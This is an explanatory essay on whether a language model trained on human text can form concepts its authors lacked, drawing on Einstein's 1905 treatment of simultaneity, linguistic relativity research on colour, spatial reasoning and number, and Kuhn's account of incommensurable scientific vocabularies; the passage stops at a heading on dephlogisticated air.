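# Whether a system trained on language can think beyond the concepts that language supplies

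## What it means for a language to limit thought

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it acquires most of its abilities from text that people wrote, such as books, articles, web pages and computer code. This raises the question of whether it can think of anything for which those people had no concept. Similar questions about people are older. Linguists have long argued over whether a native language restricts what its speakers can think, and philosophers of science over whether a scientist trained in one theory can state the ideas of the theory that replaces it. Language models make new experiments on the question possible, because a laboratory can train a model only on text printed up to 1904, while nobody can raise a physicist who has read nothing later.

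### Simultaneity before and after 1905

Could that model come to think that whether two events happen at the same time depends on the observer? In Newton's physics, time passes equally everywhere, so two distant explosions either happen together or do not, however the observer is moving. Einstein (1905) rejected this view within the first few pages of *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*.

He starts from a homely remark. To say that a train arrives at seven is to say that the arrival and the pointing of the watch's small hand to 7 are simultaneous. That will do for events beside the watch. For events far away one needs a second clock, and a rule for deciding when the two clocks agree. Einstein's rule uses light. A ray leaves clock A when A shows t<sub>A</sub>, reflects at clock B when B shows t<sub>B</sub>, and returns when A shows t′<sub>A</sub>. The clocks are synchronous if

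t<sub>B</sub> − t<sub>A</sub> = t′<sub>A</sub> − t<sub>B</sub>,

that is, if the trip out takes as long as the trip back.

A rod of length r now moves lengthwise at speed v, with a clock at each end. Both clocks agree with the clocks of the "stationary" observers they pass. Light travels at the same speed c however its source moves. On the way out, the front end moves away from the ray, so the trip takes r/(c − v). On the way back, the rear end moves toward the ray, so the trip takes r/(c + v). If the rod moves at half the speed of light and r is the distance light covers in one microsecond, the trip out lasts two microseconds and the trip back two thirds of a microsecond. Observers riding on the rod, who apply the same rule, therefore find that their clocks disagree, while the stationary observers find that they agree. Einstein concludes that simultaneity has no "absolute signification".

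This took Einstein, by his own estimate, seven years or more. The historian John Norton, in *Einstein for Everyone*, traces the work to a puzzle in Maxwell's theory of electricity, the accepted theory at the time. According to that theory, when a magnet moves past a wire, an electric field arises and drives a current. When the wire moves past the magnet instead, no such field arises, but a different force drives the same current. Einstein could not believe that these were two different cases. He wanted the laws to be the same for every steadily moving observer, and he first tried to achieve this by letting the speed of light vary with the speed of its source, but that failed. After a long talk with his friend Michele Besso, he realized that the problem was the concept of time, and five weeks later he had the theory. Norton thinks that reading the philosophers Hume and Mach, who held that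 experience must justify a concept, gave Einstein the courage to drop absolute simultaneity. But Norton considers the problems in electrodynamics more important than the philosophy.

All of this material was in libraries in 1904, along with work by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré that came closer to the answer. An editorial note to the Einstein Papers' *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* quotes his remark that we have no direct intuition of whether events in two different places are simultaneous. Peter Galison recounts in Edge's *Einstein and Poincaré* that Poincaré's 1898 article compared the problem to two telegraphers exchanging signals to fix their difference in longitude. In 1900 Poincaré used light signals between moving observers to give a physical meaning to "local time", which had been a mathematical device of the physicist Hendrik Lorentz. But he kept the ether, the medium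 that was supposed to carry light, and with it a distinction between true time and local time. Researchers have begun to run the experiment with "vintage" models, which read only text from before a chosen date, and anyone who runs it with the 1904 library must decide how much of a hint Poincaré gives.

### Words, concepts and vocabularies

A concept, in the sense used here, is a representation that a thinker uses to sort things and draw inferences about them. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts. In the version of their entry at the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they describe the view that concepts are mental representations as the default in cognitive science, though it has critics. A word can stay the same while the concept it expresses changes, as happened with "simultaneous" when Einstein published special relativity in 1905.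 For a Newtonian, "the two explosions were simultaneous" is a complete statement, and it follows that every observer with good clocks will agree with it. For a physicist after Einstein, the statement is incomplete until it specifies a state of motion, and it no longer follows that every such observer will agree.

People can also have a concept without a word for it. Most people can tell many faces apart but can describe almost none of them. In *Language models and the ineffable*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott remarks that the only descriptions of faces that really fit are of the kind "they look exactly like" someone the listener knows. English speakers have similar difficulty with smells, and agree much less on what to call an odour than on what to call a colour or a shape. But the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name odours as consistently as sights, so the difficulty comes from English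 and not from the human sense of smell. Researchers who study animals use "concept" without assuming that words are involved. One of their questions, according to *Concepts* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is whether an animal can learn an abstract category such as same/different.

Brain damage separates the two more drastically. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that language and thought come apart in the brain, and part of their case rests on people with aphasia, whose injuries have left them struggling with words and grammar. Some of these people can still play chess and do algebra. Shown 123 and 321, they can work out that 456 should go with 654, according to Deccan Herald's *Do we need language to think?*

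People also often have the words but lack the concepts. Barretto (2026), in *Languages as designed latent spaces*, points out that an articulate person who has picked up a little of a field's jargon can talk plausible nonsense about it but would fail at once if asked to do the work.

A system's *representational vocabulary* is the set of basic units from which it builds its representations. These units need not be words. In Morse code, they are dots, dashes and pauses. The same object can also have units at several levels, as a novel consists of both sentences and letters. An idea may therefore be outside the vocabulary at one level but inside it at another. For example, no sentence in a 1904 dictionary states the relativity of simultaneity, but a sentence stating it could be written with the same alphabet.

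### Three ways of falling short

People who say that a language limits thought may have any of three things in mind.

A thought is **inexpressible** in a system if no combination of the system's units amounts to it. For example, a piano has no key between E and F, so a pianist at the keyboard cannot play the note halfway between them. Practice or a longer piece of music would not help. The pianist would need a different instrument or a different tuning.

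A thought is **expressible but out of reach** when some combination of the language's units expresses it, but the system cannot find that combination with the effort available. A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 possible codes, and anyone can set any of them. At two seconds a code, a thief would need about five and a half hours to try them all, and could try only 300 in ten minutes. The number of candidates a system can try before it must stop is its *search budget*. A good clue can help as much as a large search budget.

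A thought is **reachable but not habitual** when the system could find it with the effort it has but usually does something else. A commuter may drive the same road to work for years while knowing every street of a shorter route. A closed road or a passenger's question is enough to make them switch.

Knowing that a model failed to have an idea does little to show which limit it ran into, because different limits can look identical from outside. Suppose a model has read physics up to 1904 and goes on treating simultaneity as absolute. It might lack the means to represent the alternative. It might have the means but never find the right arrangement among billions. Or it might be writing what physicists of 1904 wrote, and would do better if someone asked it how one checks that two distant clocks agree. The first limit calls for new units, the second for more or better-guided search, and the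 third for a different prompt.

A text-only model also cannot be tested on anything that words cannot express. As Trott observes, a researcher has to put the task into words and judge an answer in words. If the researcher can do that, a model could in principle have learned to handle the task from words.

### How a language model works

The model first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while "simultaneity" may take two or three. The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its *hidden state*, and revises the list repeatedly in a series of layers. Each layer draws on the hidden states of earlier tokens, so the numbers for "hand" in "the small hand", after a mention of a watch, differ from those for "hand" in "shake my hand".

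The model uses the hidden state at the last token to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "That train arrives here at 7", a good model gives "o'clock" a high probability and "magnet" a probability close to zero. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until it has produced, for example, a whole essay.

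Current models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, much as a person works through a problem on paper. Everything a model writes becomes part of its input, so each step can build on the ones before it. A model that has just written "the trip out takes longer than the trip back" can use that sentence when it computes what to write next.

All these computations depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. *Pretraining* sets most of them. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Developers then train the model further, in part by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the kinds of output that scored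 well more likely. Today's models therefore still begin by learning to predict human text, but they also learn in other ways.

A language model represents information in at least two vocabularies. The first is its set of tokens, which in most current models includes units small enough to spell any text. A model with no knowledge of Einstein's paper could therefore, in principle, write all of it. The second vocabulary is in the hidden states, where researchers look for *features*, patterns of numbers that each respond to one property of the input. If a language model has concepts, the hidden states are the place to look for them, and a limit on those concepts need not match any limit on the strings the model can produce.

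### The supplied-concepts argument

The worry that a language model cannot get beyond the ideas of its authors can now take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. A model gets its concepts only from its training text.
2. That text contains only concepts that its authors had.
3. A system can think only thoughts built from concepts it has.
4. Building from old concepts never yields a truly new one.

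The *supplied-concepts argument* concludes that a model cannot think outside the set of concepts held by the people who wrote its training text. It concerns thoughts that the model cannot express at all, so if the argument is sound, neither a larger search budget nor a cleverer prompt will help.

Physicists in 1904 had the concepts of clocks, light rays, coordinates and absolute simultaneity. According to the argument, a model trained on the library of that year would acquire these concepts and could combine them freely, but no combination would be the concept that Einstein introduced. The last step needs scrutiny because Einstein's definition of simultaneity uses only clocks, light and the equality of two durations. Anyone who accepts premise 4 has to say what the new concept contains beyond that definition, while rejecting the premise means explaining why Einstein still needed years when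 he already had every ingredient.

Heninger (2024), in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, gives a full version of the reasoning. The title borrows a term from algebra. The span of a set of vectors is everything one can reach by stretching them and adding them together. Two arrows drawn on a sheet of paper, unless they lie along one line, can reach any point on the sheet but no point above it. Heninger applies this, as an analogy, to all the thoughts anyone has ever had. Neural networks, which include language models, combine their architecture, training data, current input and sometimes random numbers, layer after layer. On this view, they may be better at combining than any human but will never produce an idea outside the span of what they combine. Heninger predicts that it would be surprising if, by 2050, a model trained to prove theorems in Euclid's geometry invented hyperbolic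 geometry, or one that fits classical physics to data invented quantum mechanics.

Barretto likewise calls language models "symbol manipulators, not creators of symbols". On this view, people made language over millennia by studying and classifying the world, and a model works within the language they made. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins reaches a related conclusion by looking at society. He grants that computers make discoveries where the entities and rules are already fixed, as in chess or protein folding. But he argues that much of science consists of deciding what to look for and what counts as a result, and that the language for this belongs to groups of people that a model can imitate but has not joined.

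On the other side, the software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, does not "buy this argument even a little bit". People too get their ideas by reshuffling what they have read and lived through, mostly without noticing, and so "Humans are thus also bounded by their training data". (Goedecke's essay also takes it that models had not yet had any notable ideas, which is out of date.)

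Heninger and Goedecke largely agree about the machine, which both describe as recombining, but they differ about people. Premises 3 and 4 apply to any system, including people, so Heninger has to exempt humans and gives two reasons for doing so. First, there was once a time with no thoughts in the world, so some organism must have had a thought that was not a recombination of earlier ones. Second, after a school for deaf children opened in Nicaragua in 1977, a few hundred pupils with no shared language created one, complete with grammar, within a decade. Heninger considers that far too little time for them to have found it by trying out gestures.

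Heninger also sees a way around the limit, which is to treat a new idea as a combination of smaller units. For example, chess programs began advancing the pawn at the edge of the board in the middle of the game more often than grandmasters did, and grandmasters later learned the strategy from them. The strategy was new, but it was a recombination of moves, and the programs could find it because the set of plausible moves is small enough to search. Heninger doubts that this approach will always work, since the right set of smaller units may be hard to identify, too large to search, or nonexistent. Heninger also says that nobody knows how human brains get beyond the span of what they already have.

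## Whether human languages limit what their speakers can think

Premise 3 of the supplied-concepts argument holds that a system can think only thoughts built from concepts it has. This alone does not make language the limit, because some concepts do not come from words. People who can tell many faces apart but describe almost none of them have such concepts. Language is the limit only if people also get their concepts from their language and cannot think what they cannot say in it. This further claim is called *linguistic determinism*. If it were true of people, it would be a strong precedent for the same limit in machines.

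### What Sapir and Whorf wrote

Most discussions trace the idea that language limits thought to two American linguists, Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. Sapir wrote in 1929 that people are very much at the mercy of the language their society uses. Whorf, his student, studied Hopi and other indigenous languages of the Americas. Gorrie writes in *Why the worst idea in linguistics won't die* (2026) that Whorf took the grammar of these languages as evidence that their speakers experienced the world quite differently from English speakers.

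Whorf wrote that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* points out that he thought single words mattered less than grammar, the patterns that run through whole sentences and that speakers follow without noticing. His remarks about snow nevertheless grew into the popular story that the Inuit have dozens or hundreds of words for it.

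Neither Sapir nor Whorf framed a hypothesis that an experiment could test. Whorf presented his principle as a fact that linguists had discovered by comparing languages. He also believed that people think in English, Sanskrit or Chinese, so he took it for granted that grammar shapes thought. The linguist Harry Hoijer coined the name "Sapir-Whorf hypothesis" in 1954, after both men had died, but he did not state the hypothesis either. In the same year, the psychologists Roger Brown and Eric Lenneberg asked the narrower question of how a language's colour words relate to the way its speakers classify colours.

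Later writers separated determinism from *linguistic relativity*, the weaker thesis that differences between languages influence how their speakers think. If determinism is true, speakers of a language cannot have some thoughts at all, whereas if only relativity is true, they can have those thoughts but may not do so habitually. Gorrie writes that determinism "has been dead among linguists for half a century", while evidence supports relativity.

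Relativity can also be stated too vaguely to be worth testing, since nobody doubts that language has some influence on thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls for a claim in two parts, one about language and one about something other than language. Tamil speakers, for example, must choose between a "we" that includes the listener and a "we" that does not. English speakers can add "but not you", but usually don't. A researcher would have to show that Tamil speakers also pay more attention than English speakers to who belongs to a group when they are not speaking. The psychologist Dan Slobin thinks that a language directs attention to the distinctions it requires while a person is preparing to speak or write, and that the effect fades soon afterwards.

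### Two Russian words for blue

Russian has no single word for blue. Speakers must call light blue *goluboy* and dark blue *siniy*, and the two are as separate for them as blue and green are in English. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) asked whether having separate words makes Russian speakers quicker to tell the two apart.

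Earlier experiments had mostly asked people to remember colours or to judge which ones went together. The psychologist Steven Pinker had objected that people in such experiments might be using colour names to help them remember, or to settle a question with no right answer. Winawer and colleagues therefore showed three blue squares at once, one above and two below, and asked which of the lower squares was identical to the upper one. The squares stayed on the screen until the person pressed a key. There was always a correct answer, and people gave it about 96% of the time, so the researchers compared how long they took.

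The team tested 21 Russian speakers and 21 English speakers, not counting people whose data they excluded. Everyone did the task in three conditions: alone, while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and while remembering a pattern of shaded squares in a grid. The grid was as hard to remember as the digits but occupied spatial memory instead of language. Each person also sorted the 20 blues in the experiment into light and dark, which gave the researchers a personal boundary for each of them. For the harder comparisons, between similar shades, the average times in milliseconds were:

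| Second task | Russian speakers, shades across the boundary | Russian speakers, shades on one side | English speakers, shades across the boundary | English speakers, shades on one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Remembering a grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Rehearsing digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

Russian speakers were about an eighth of a second faster at telling two shades of blue apart when Russian has different names for them. They kept this advantage while holding a grid pattern in memory, but lost it while silently rehearsing a string of digits. English speakers had no reliable advantage in any condition, although they drew the line between light and dark blue in almost exactly the same place as the Russian speakers.

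*What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* sets out two ways to explain such a difference. Years of using two words might have trained the Russian speakers' vision, or the words might come to mind during the task and help with the decision. Repeating a number should not stop trained vision from working, so the result favours the second explanation. The English speakers could plainly distinguish the two blues too. Winawer and colleagues write that Russian speakers "cannot avoid distinguishing" them, because they must do so to speak normal Russian.

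Even this modest effect may not be real. In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) ran the same matching task in two experiments, with 40 and 30 trials for each pair of colours instead of four. They found no advantage at the boundary among 17 Russian speakers in Aberdeen or 20 in Moscow. They suspect that the original result came from the darker blues, which were slower to tell apart. Dark pairs would have raised the average time for shades on the same side of the boundary, especially in the Russian group, which was slower overall. But their experiments left out the digits and the grid, and a difficulty with dark shades does not obviously explain why only the digits removed the advantage. The original data are also odd in that, with no second task, the Russian speakers were faster when similar shades fell on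 opposite sides of the boundary but chose correctly less often, 87% of the time against 93%.

If the effect exists, then, it amounts to a fraction of a second on a difficult comparison that speakers of both languages can make.

### Left and right, uphill and downhill

Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, may describe a cup as uphill or downhill of a plate where a Dutch speaker would say left or right. The psycholinguist Stephen Levinson and his group showed people a row of toy animals on a table, then had them turn around and lay out the same row on another table. Dutch speakers mostly kept the left-to-right order. Tzeltal speakers mostly kept the direction in the landscape, so an animal that had been heading north still headed north, although to the speaker it now faced the other way.

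Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman replied in 2002 that the surroundings might explain the difference. They gave similar tests to English-speaking American students and found that the way the students rebuilt the row of toys depended on which landmarks they could see. Levinson's group answered that lining toys up with a nearby landmark differs from keeping track of a fixed direction across the land. The task has two reasonable solutions, and the dispute is about what makes people prefer one. Whichever side is right, the task gives little support to determinism, because Dutch speakers can point north and Tzeltal speakers can tell one hand from the other.

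### Exact numbers without number words

Determinism is more likely to hold for numbers, because some languages have very few words for them. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Gordon (2004) studied the Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon who numbered fewer than 200 by his count. He took their number words to mean roughly "one", "two" and "many", and wanted to know whether people with such a vocabulary can tell four objects from five.

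He counted a missing word as a limit of a language only if it belonged to the basic vocabulary that every competent speaker knows, as number words do in English. English had no word for quarks until physicists needed one, but people who spoke it before then were still speaking English. By this standard, a term missing from a 1904 physics book is not a limit of the language the book was written in.

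In the simplest of Gordon's tasks, he laid out a row of batteries and asked a Pirahã participant to lay out the same number. Participants were nearly always right with up to two or three batteries, and right about three quarters of the time with more. In several harder versions, such as when Gordon showed the objects for only a second, accuracy on the largest sets fell much further, sometimes to zero. Their answers still averaged close to the right number, and the spread grew in proportion to the size of the set. The standard deviation was about 15% of the number shown, or a little over one object for a set of eight. College students who estimate a quantity without counting are about equally inexact. Gordon concluded that the Pirahã estimated larger quantities and could not represent them exactly, and called this "a rare and perhaps unique case for strong linguistic determinism". His evidence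 came from seven people, and most of it from four of them.

Four years later, for *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues returned to the Pirahã with spools of thread and balloons. They first tested the number words. When they added spools one at a time, speakers called a single spool *hói*, the word Gordon had translated as "one". When they started from ten and took spools away, some speakers used *hói* for as many as six. A word for exactly one, or even roughly one, would not cover six, so *hói* probably means something like "few" or "fewer". They concluded that Pirahã has no word for any exact number.

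Fourteen adults then matched balloons to spools. They got 54 of 56 trials right when the spools stood in plain view in an evenly spaced row, and 50 when the spacing was uneven. They got only 24 right when the experimenter hid the spools behind a folder before they answered. They did equally badly when the row of spools pointed away from them, so that they could not put each balloon beside its spool. When the experimenter dropped spools one by one into a cup, the nine people who took that test got 12 of 36 right. Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's participants did worse on the simple row because his batteries could roll on an uneven surface.

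People can match the evenly spaced row by putting one balloon next to each spool. They don't need to represent "seven" to do this, but they do need to understand that one balloon too many spoils the match. Frank and colleagues therefore credit the Pirahã with the concept of one, and with the idea that two groups can be exactly equal, although the Pirahã have no words for either. The Pirahã lack a way to keep track of an exact quantity across a gap in time or space. English speakers use number words to remember and compare exact quantities across such gaps, and Frank and colleagues call these words a "cognitive technology", comparable to alphabetic writing.

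Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* reports that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene did not believe the result and that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke pointed to possible biases in the experiment. Other researchers later repeated the simple matching task with Pirahã speakers, who again could not reliably match more than three objects, even though they had nothing to remember. Researchers therefore still dispute whether people without number words grasp exact equality for larger groups.

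Evidence from other Amazonian peoples supports at least the claim about memory and calculation. The language of the Mundurukú has no words for numbers above five. In *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004), Pica and colleagues found that the Mundurukú could compare and add large quantities approximately, but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. The Tsimane' of Bolivia allow a sharper comparison, because their language has words for large numbers but some speakers can count only to about 20. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Benjamin Pitt and colleagues gave matching tasks to such speakers and to others who could count to 40 or more. Both groups did well on simple tasks. On harder ones, people tended to switch from exact matching to estimating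 at about the highest number they could count to.

Pitt and colleagues conclude that a list of number words "not only facilitates large exact number representations but also enables them", as quoted by the Association for Psychological Science. This falls short of determinism, because the Tsimane' in the study all speak the same language and differ in how much of a counting system they have learned. Someone who can count to 20 can learn to count to 40 without changing languages. The system doesn't have to consist of words, either. "You could use your fingers," says Edward Gibson, who co-wrote both the Pirahã and the Tsimane' studies, in Medical Xpress (2022). He says people need some independent representation of the numbers.

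Da Silva Sinha and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with claims about what a language lacks. According to an earlier description, the number words in Awetý, another Amazonian language, stopped at five or ten. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues found a shared system that goes up to exactly twenty, and twelve Awetý speakers did about as well as twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese on tasks with quantities in that range.

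The studies of number suggest that someone without a counting system could in principle express a thought such as "there were exactly seven" but could not reach it in practice. Such a person can understand what it takes for two groups to match, at least when the groups are small, but has no dependable way to remember a larger quantity exactly. The psychologist Susan Carey has studied the separate question of how children come to understand number words.

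### Thinking when language is gone

Determinism also predicts that people who lose their language will lose most of their thoughts. But some people with severe aphasia can still play chess and do algebra. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson combine this evidence with brain scans of healthy people. The brain areas that respond when a person reads or listens to sentences respond little when the same person does arithmetic or solves a logic problem. Those tasks rely mostly on other areas.

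In Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues' *The role of language in human and machine intelligence* (2025), a set of symposium abstracts, the neuroscientist Anna Ivanova reports evidence that the language areas are not where the brain keeps the meanings of things. She describes a separate network, next to the language areas, that responds when people work on questions about meaning, whether the questions come as sentences or as pictures.

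This is strong evidence that an adult brain can use concepts without using language, but weaker evidence about how it acquired them. The chess players with aphasia had spent decades talking, reading and listening to explanations before their injuries, and could have learned a concept through language that they later used without it. Infants and animals, who have never had language, provide some evidence that concepts can form without it. They keep track of objects, distinguish agents from things, and expect causes to have effects, although nobody has found an animal that does algebra.

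Fedorenko and colleagues accept that language transformed human culture by letting people pass on what they know. They think language reflects the sophistication of human thought but did not produce it.

### How language may extend thought

Others think that language plays a larger role in an individual's thinking. Darwin held that a long train of thought needs words just as a long calculation needs figures or algebra. Spelke and the philosopher Peter Carruthers have argued that language lets people combine kinds of knowledge that other animals keep apart, such as knowledge of places and colours. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and suggested that a mind with language may be so different from one without it that calling both minds is a mistake.

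These views can hold even if linguistic determinism is false. Language might make many thoughts easier to reach without being the only way to reach any of them, just as someone who loses their calculator still understands multiplication but will get through fewer sums. The experiments on number fit this account well.

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that language models are new evidence for this side. Engineers have built neural networks to recognise faces, play board games, drive cars and predict the next frames of a video, and many do one job extremely well. According to Rothschild, only networks trained on large amounts of language reason well across many subjects, drawing on physics, people's motives and numbers in a single inference. Board-game programs, for instance, typically need far more practice than a person to learn each new game.

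Rothschild's explanation is that language compresses the world. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits on a computer, while a 15-second video of the theft, at poor video-call quality, takes up about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's coat and the colour of the pavement, and a system that predicts what happens next has to separate these details from the ones that matter. Whoever wrote the sentence has already done that. There are also far fewer possible next words than possible next frames. Language can describe almost anything, unlike a compact notation such as chess notation, which can describe only chess. Rothschild's slogan is that natural language "makes general inference computationally tractable", which means that a computer can do it with a feasible amount of work.

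This claim is about effort, so it does not contradict Fedorenko and colleagues' view that no tested form of thought requires language. It does count against the philosopher Jerry Fodor's older idea that nobody could learn a language without already having an equally expressive inner language of thought. Rothschild argues that a network that started with no such inner language has now learned to reason from text.

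Rothschild also says that some results would prove him wrong, such as a system with no training on language that learned to continue videos in ways that required a good understanding of causes, people and quantities. In a 2026 note on his 2024 essay, he says that newer systems that learn from video would now need discussion, though he does not expect them to change the basic argument. A more fundamental difficulty is that training on text gives a model both a compact way to represent the world and an enormous amount of recorded information about it. Rothschild acknowledges that the two are hard to separate, in models and in children. Language models might therefore owe their success less to the format of language than to the information people have recorded in it.

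### What carries over to machines

The evidence against determinism depends heavily on people having sources of concepts besides language. English speakers can tell the two blues apart because light from both reaches their eyes. The Pirahã could match balloons to spools because they could see the objects and move them. People are also born with abilities that evolved long before language. A model trained only on text has none of these sources. When people's words leave something out, it cannot look at the thing itself. So the failure of determinism for people does not show that premise 3 is harmless for a text-only model.

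Text contains a good deal of indirect information about the senses, since people often write about what they see and hear, but that information has gaps. Ivanova finds that language models do surprisingly well on social concepts but consistently worse on physical and spatial ones, which suggests that language alone may be a poor way to learn about the physical world. This is a smaller obstacle for models also trained on images or sound.

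Rothschild's explanation for the models' success also revives the supplied-concepts argument in another form. Networks that learn from images have to work out which features of a scene matter. Language models, on his account, receive many of their abstractions ready-made, because the people who wrote the text had already sorted the world into bicycles, thefts and owners. This saves a great deal of work, but it also means that many of the concepts a model starts with are human, in line with premises 1 and 2.

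Two findings about people are also relevant to systems trained on language, though they don't prove anything about those systems. The first is that a thinker's concepts need not match its vocabulary. Words can still affect how a network represents things. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* describes a brain-like network that separated shades of blue more strongly after training with Russian colour words than with English ones. The second finding is that symbols help a thinker retain exact information. A Tsimane' speaker who counts to "seventeen" can remember that number while moving to the next table, and a model that has written "17" can read it again several steps later.

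## Paradigms and conceptual schemes in science

English speakers can tell the Russian colors *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue) apart as soon as someone points out the difference. The vocabulary of a science may be harder to think beyond, because students learn it together with a theory and then use it to decide what to investigate. A chemist in 1770 could ask how much phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, a lump of charcoal contained. Chemists later stopped asking, although nobody had ever measured it. If a vocabulary can determine which questions scientists ask, a model that learned its vocabulary from them may also have learned to overlook the same things.

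### Questions inside a framework

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1950) called a set of expressions and the rules for using them a *linguistic framework*. To talk about numbers, for example, people need numerals, the general word "number", and rules for sentences such as "two plus three is five". They can then ask whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred, and answer by reasoning from the rules. Within the framework of everyday things, people answer questions by observation, such as checking whether there is a white sheet of paper on the desk or searching records to find out whether King Arthur lived. Carnap called all of these *internal* questions.

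An *external* question is about the framework as a whole, such as whether numbers really exist. Carnap thought that philosophers had argued over such questions for centuries because the questions have no factual answer. In his view, we can only decide whether to use the framework, and that decision is practical. Evidence can make one framework more convenient than another without forcing the choice. Every measurement yields a rational number (a ratio of whole numbers), so physicists could describe positions in space using only rational numbers, and no observation would contradict them. But they would have to give up ordinary geometry, in which the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has length √2, which is not rational. They use the real numbers to avoid this.

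In Newton's physics, whether two explosions happened at the same time is what Carnap calls an internal question, which we can answer with good clocks. Whether an event should have one time for everybody is a question about the framework, and a physicist could spend a whole career on internal questions without considering it. Carnap's distinction identifies the difficulty but makes it look easy to overcome. He says people may introduce new expressions and rules whenever these would be useful, but he does not explain how anyone thinks of the useful ones.

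### Kuhn's paradigms

Thomas Kuhn was a graduate student in physics in the 1940s when he began to read Aristotle, and he found much of it absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the text suddenly made sense when he changed how he understood a few central words. He had taken "motion" to mean a change of place, but Aristotle's word also covers growth, decay and other kinds of change.

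The central term of Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is *paradigm*. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (Sankey, 1993) explains that he used it in two senses. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an achievement that later scientists take as a model for their own work. In the broad sense, it is the network of concepts, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. Scientists usually work on the kinds of problems they learned to solve from their paradigm, but in a revolution they replace the paradigm.

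A new paradigm may change which problems scientists try to solve. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory of gravity because it did not explain why bodies attract each other, which followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected of any theory of mechanics. Once physicists accepted the theory, they stopped treating this as a proper scientific question, until general relativity answered it. Philosophers call the disappearance of such a problem "Kuhn loss". Someone who read only the textbooks written between Newton's acceptance and general relativity might never learn that the theory left this question unanswered.

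Kuhn called paradigms on either side of a revolution *incommensurable*, a term he borrowed from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. One can still compare their lengths to any precision, and Kuhn denied for decades that he had meant two theories could not be compared. He had invited the misunderstanding by writing that rival scientists "practice their trades in different worlds".

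### Two ways of sorting the same things

In his later work, Kuhn treated incommensurability as a clash between two systems of classification. Sankey regards this as a major change from Kuhn's 1962 position. McDowell (2025) argues that the thesis had always concerned local parts of a vocabulary, as Kuhn himself said.

The later account starts from the rule that two words for kinds in the same classification may not apply to the same thing unless one kind includes the other. Nothing is both a dog and a cat, but every dog is an animal. Ptolemy's astronomy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, while Copernicus counted the earth but not the sun. If "planet" has Ptolemy's meaning, "planets orbit the sun" implies that the sun orbits itself. Adding Copernicus's planets to Ptolemy's classification as another kind would break the rule, because Mars would belong to both kinds and neither includes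 the other.

A word can change its meaning without preventing translation. If everyone swapped the meanings of "left" and "right", a translator would only have to swap them back. A language that lacks a single word for something may still have a phrase for it. According to Sankey, translation between two theories fails only when one theory's vocabulary cannot define the other's terms.

In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn gives "water" as an example. Chemists in 1750 considered water essentially liquid, and their main divisions among substances were roughly the ones people now draw between solids, liquids and gases. Today's chemists call ice, water and steam a single substance, H<sub>2</sub>O. "Liquid H<sub>2</sub>O" refers to more or less what the earlier chemists called water, but the phrase belongs to a classification in which a substance can melt or boil and remain the same substance. Chemists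 adopted that classification only in the 1780s.

Kuhn's best example of how a vocabulary steers inquiry involves two imaginary students of Newton's mechanics. Both can already measure forces with a spring balance, and both have to learn the word "mass". One learns it through Newton's second law,

F = ma,

where F is the force on a body and a is its acceleration. For this student, mass is by definition what the law relates to force and acceleration, and the law of gravity is a later discovery about the world. The other student learns the word through the law of gravity,

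F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r<sup>2</sup>,

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. This student takes the second law to be the discovery. They agree about every calculation and may never notice that they differ.

Suppose astronomers then find the moon slightly off its predicted path. The first student can wonder whether the law of gravity is wrong, but will hardly question F = ma, which is part of what "mass" means to this student. The second student can question F = ma but not the law of gravity. If both laws have to change at once, the remedy cannot be stated in the existing vocabulary. Kuhn says scientists often succeed anyway, using metaphor and similar devices to stretch the meanings of their words. He thinks the most important change in the move from Newton to Einstein was in the words for space and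 time, which students learn before any mechanics.

Kuhn's account bears on premise 4 of the supplied-concepts argument, which holds that building from old concepts never yields a truly new one. He agrees that rearranging terms with their old meanings will not produce the new theory, but not that people are confined to those meanings.

### Dephlogisticated air and oxygen

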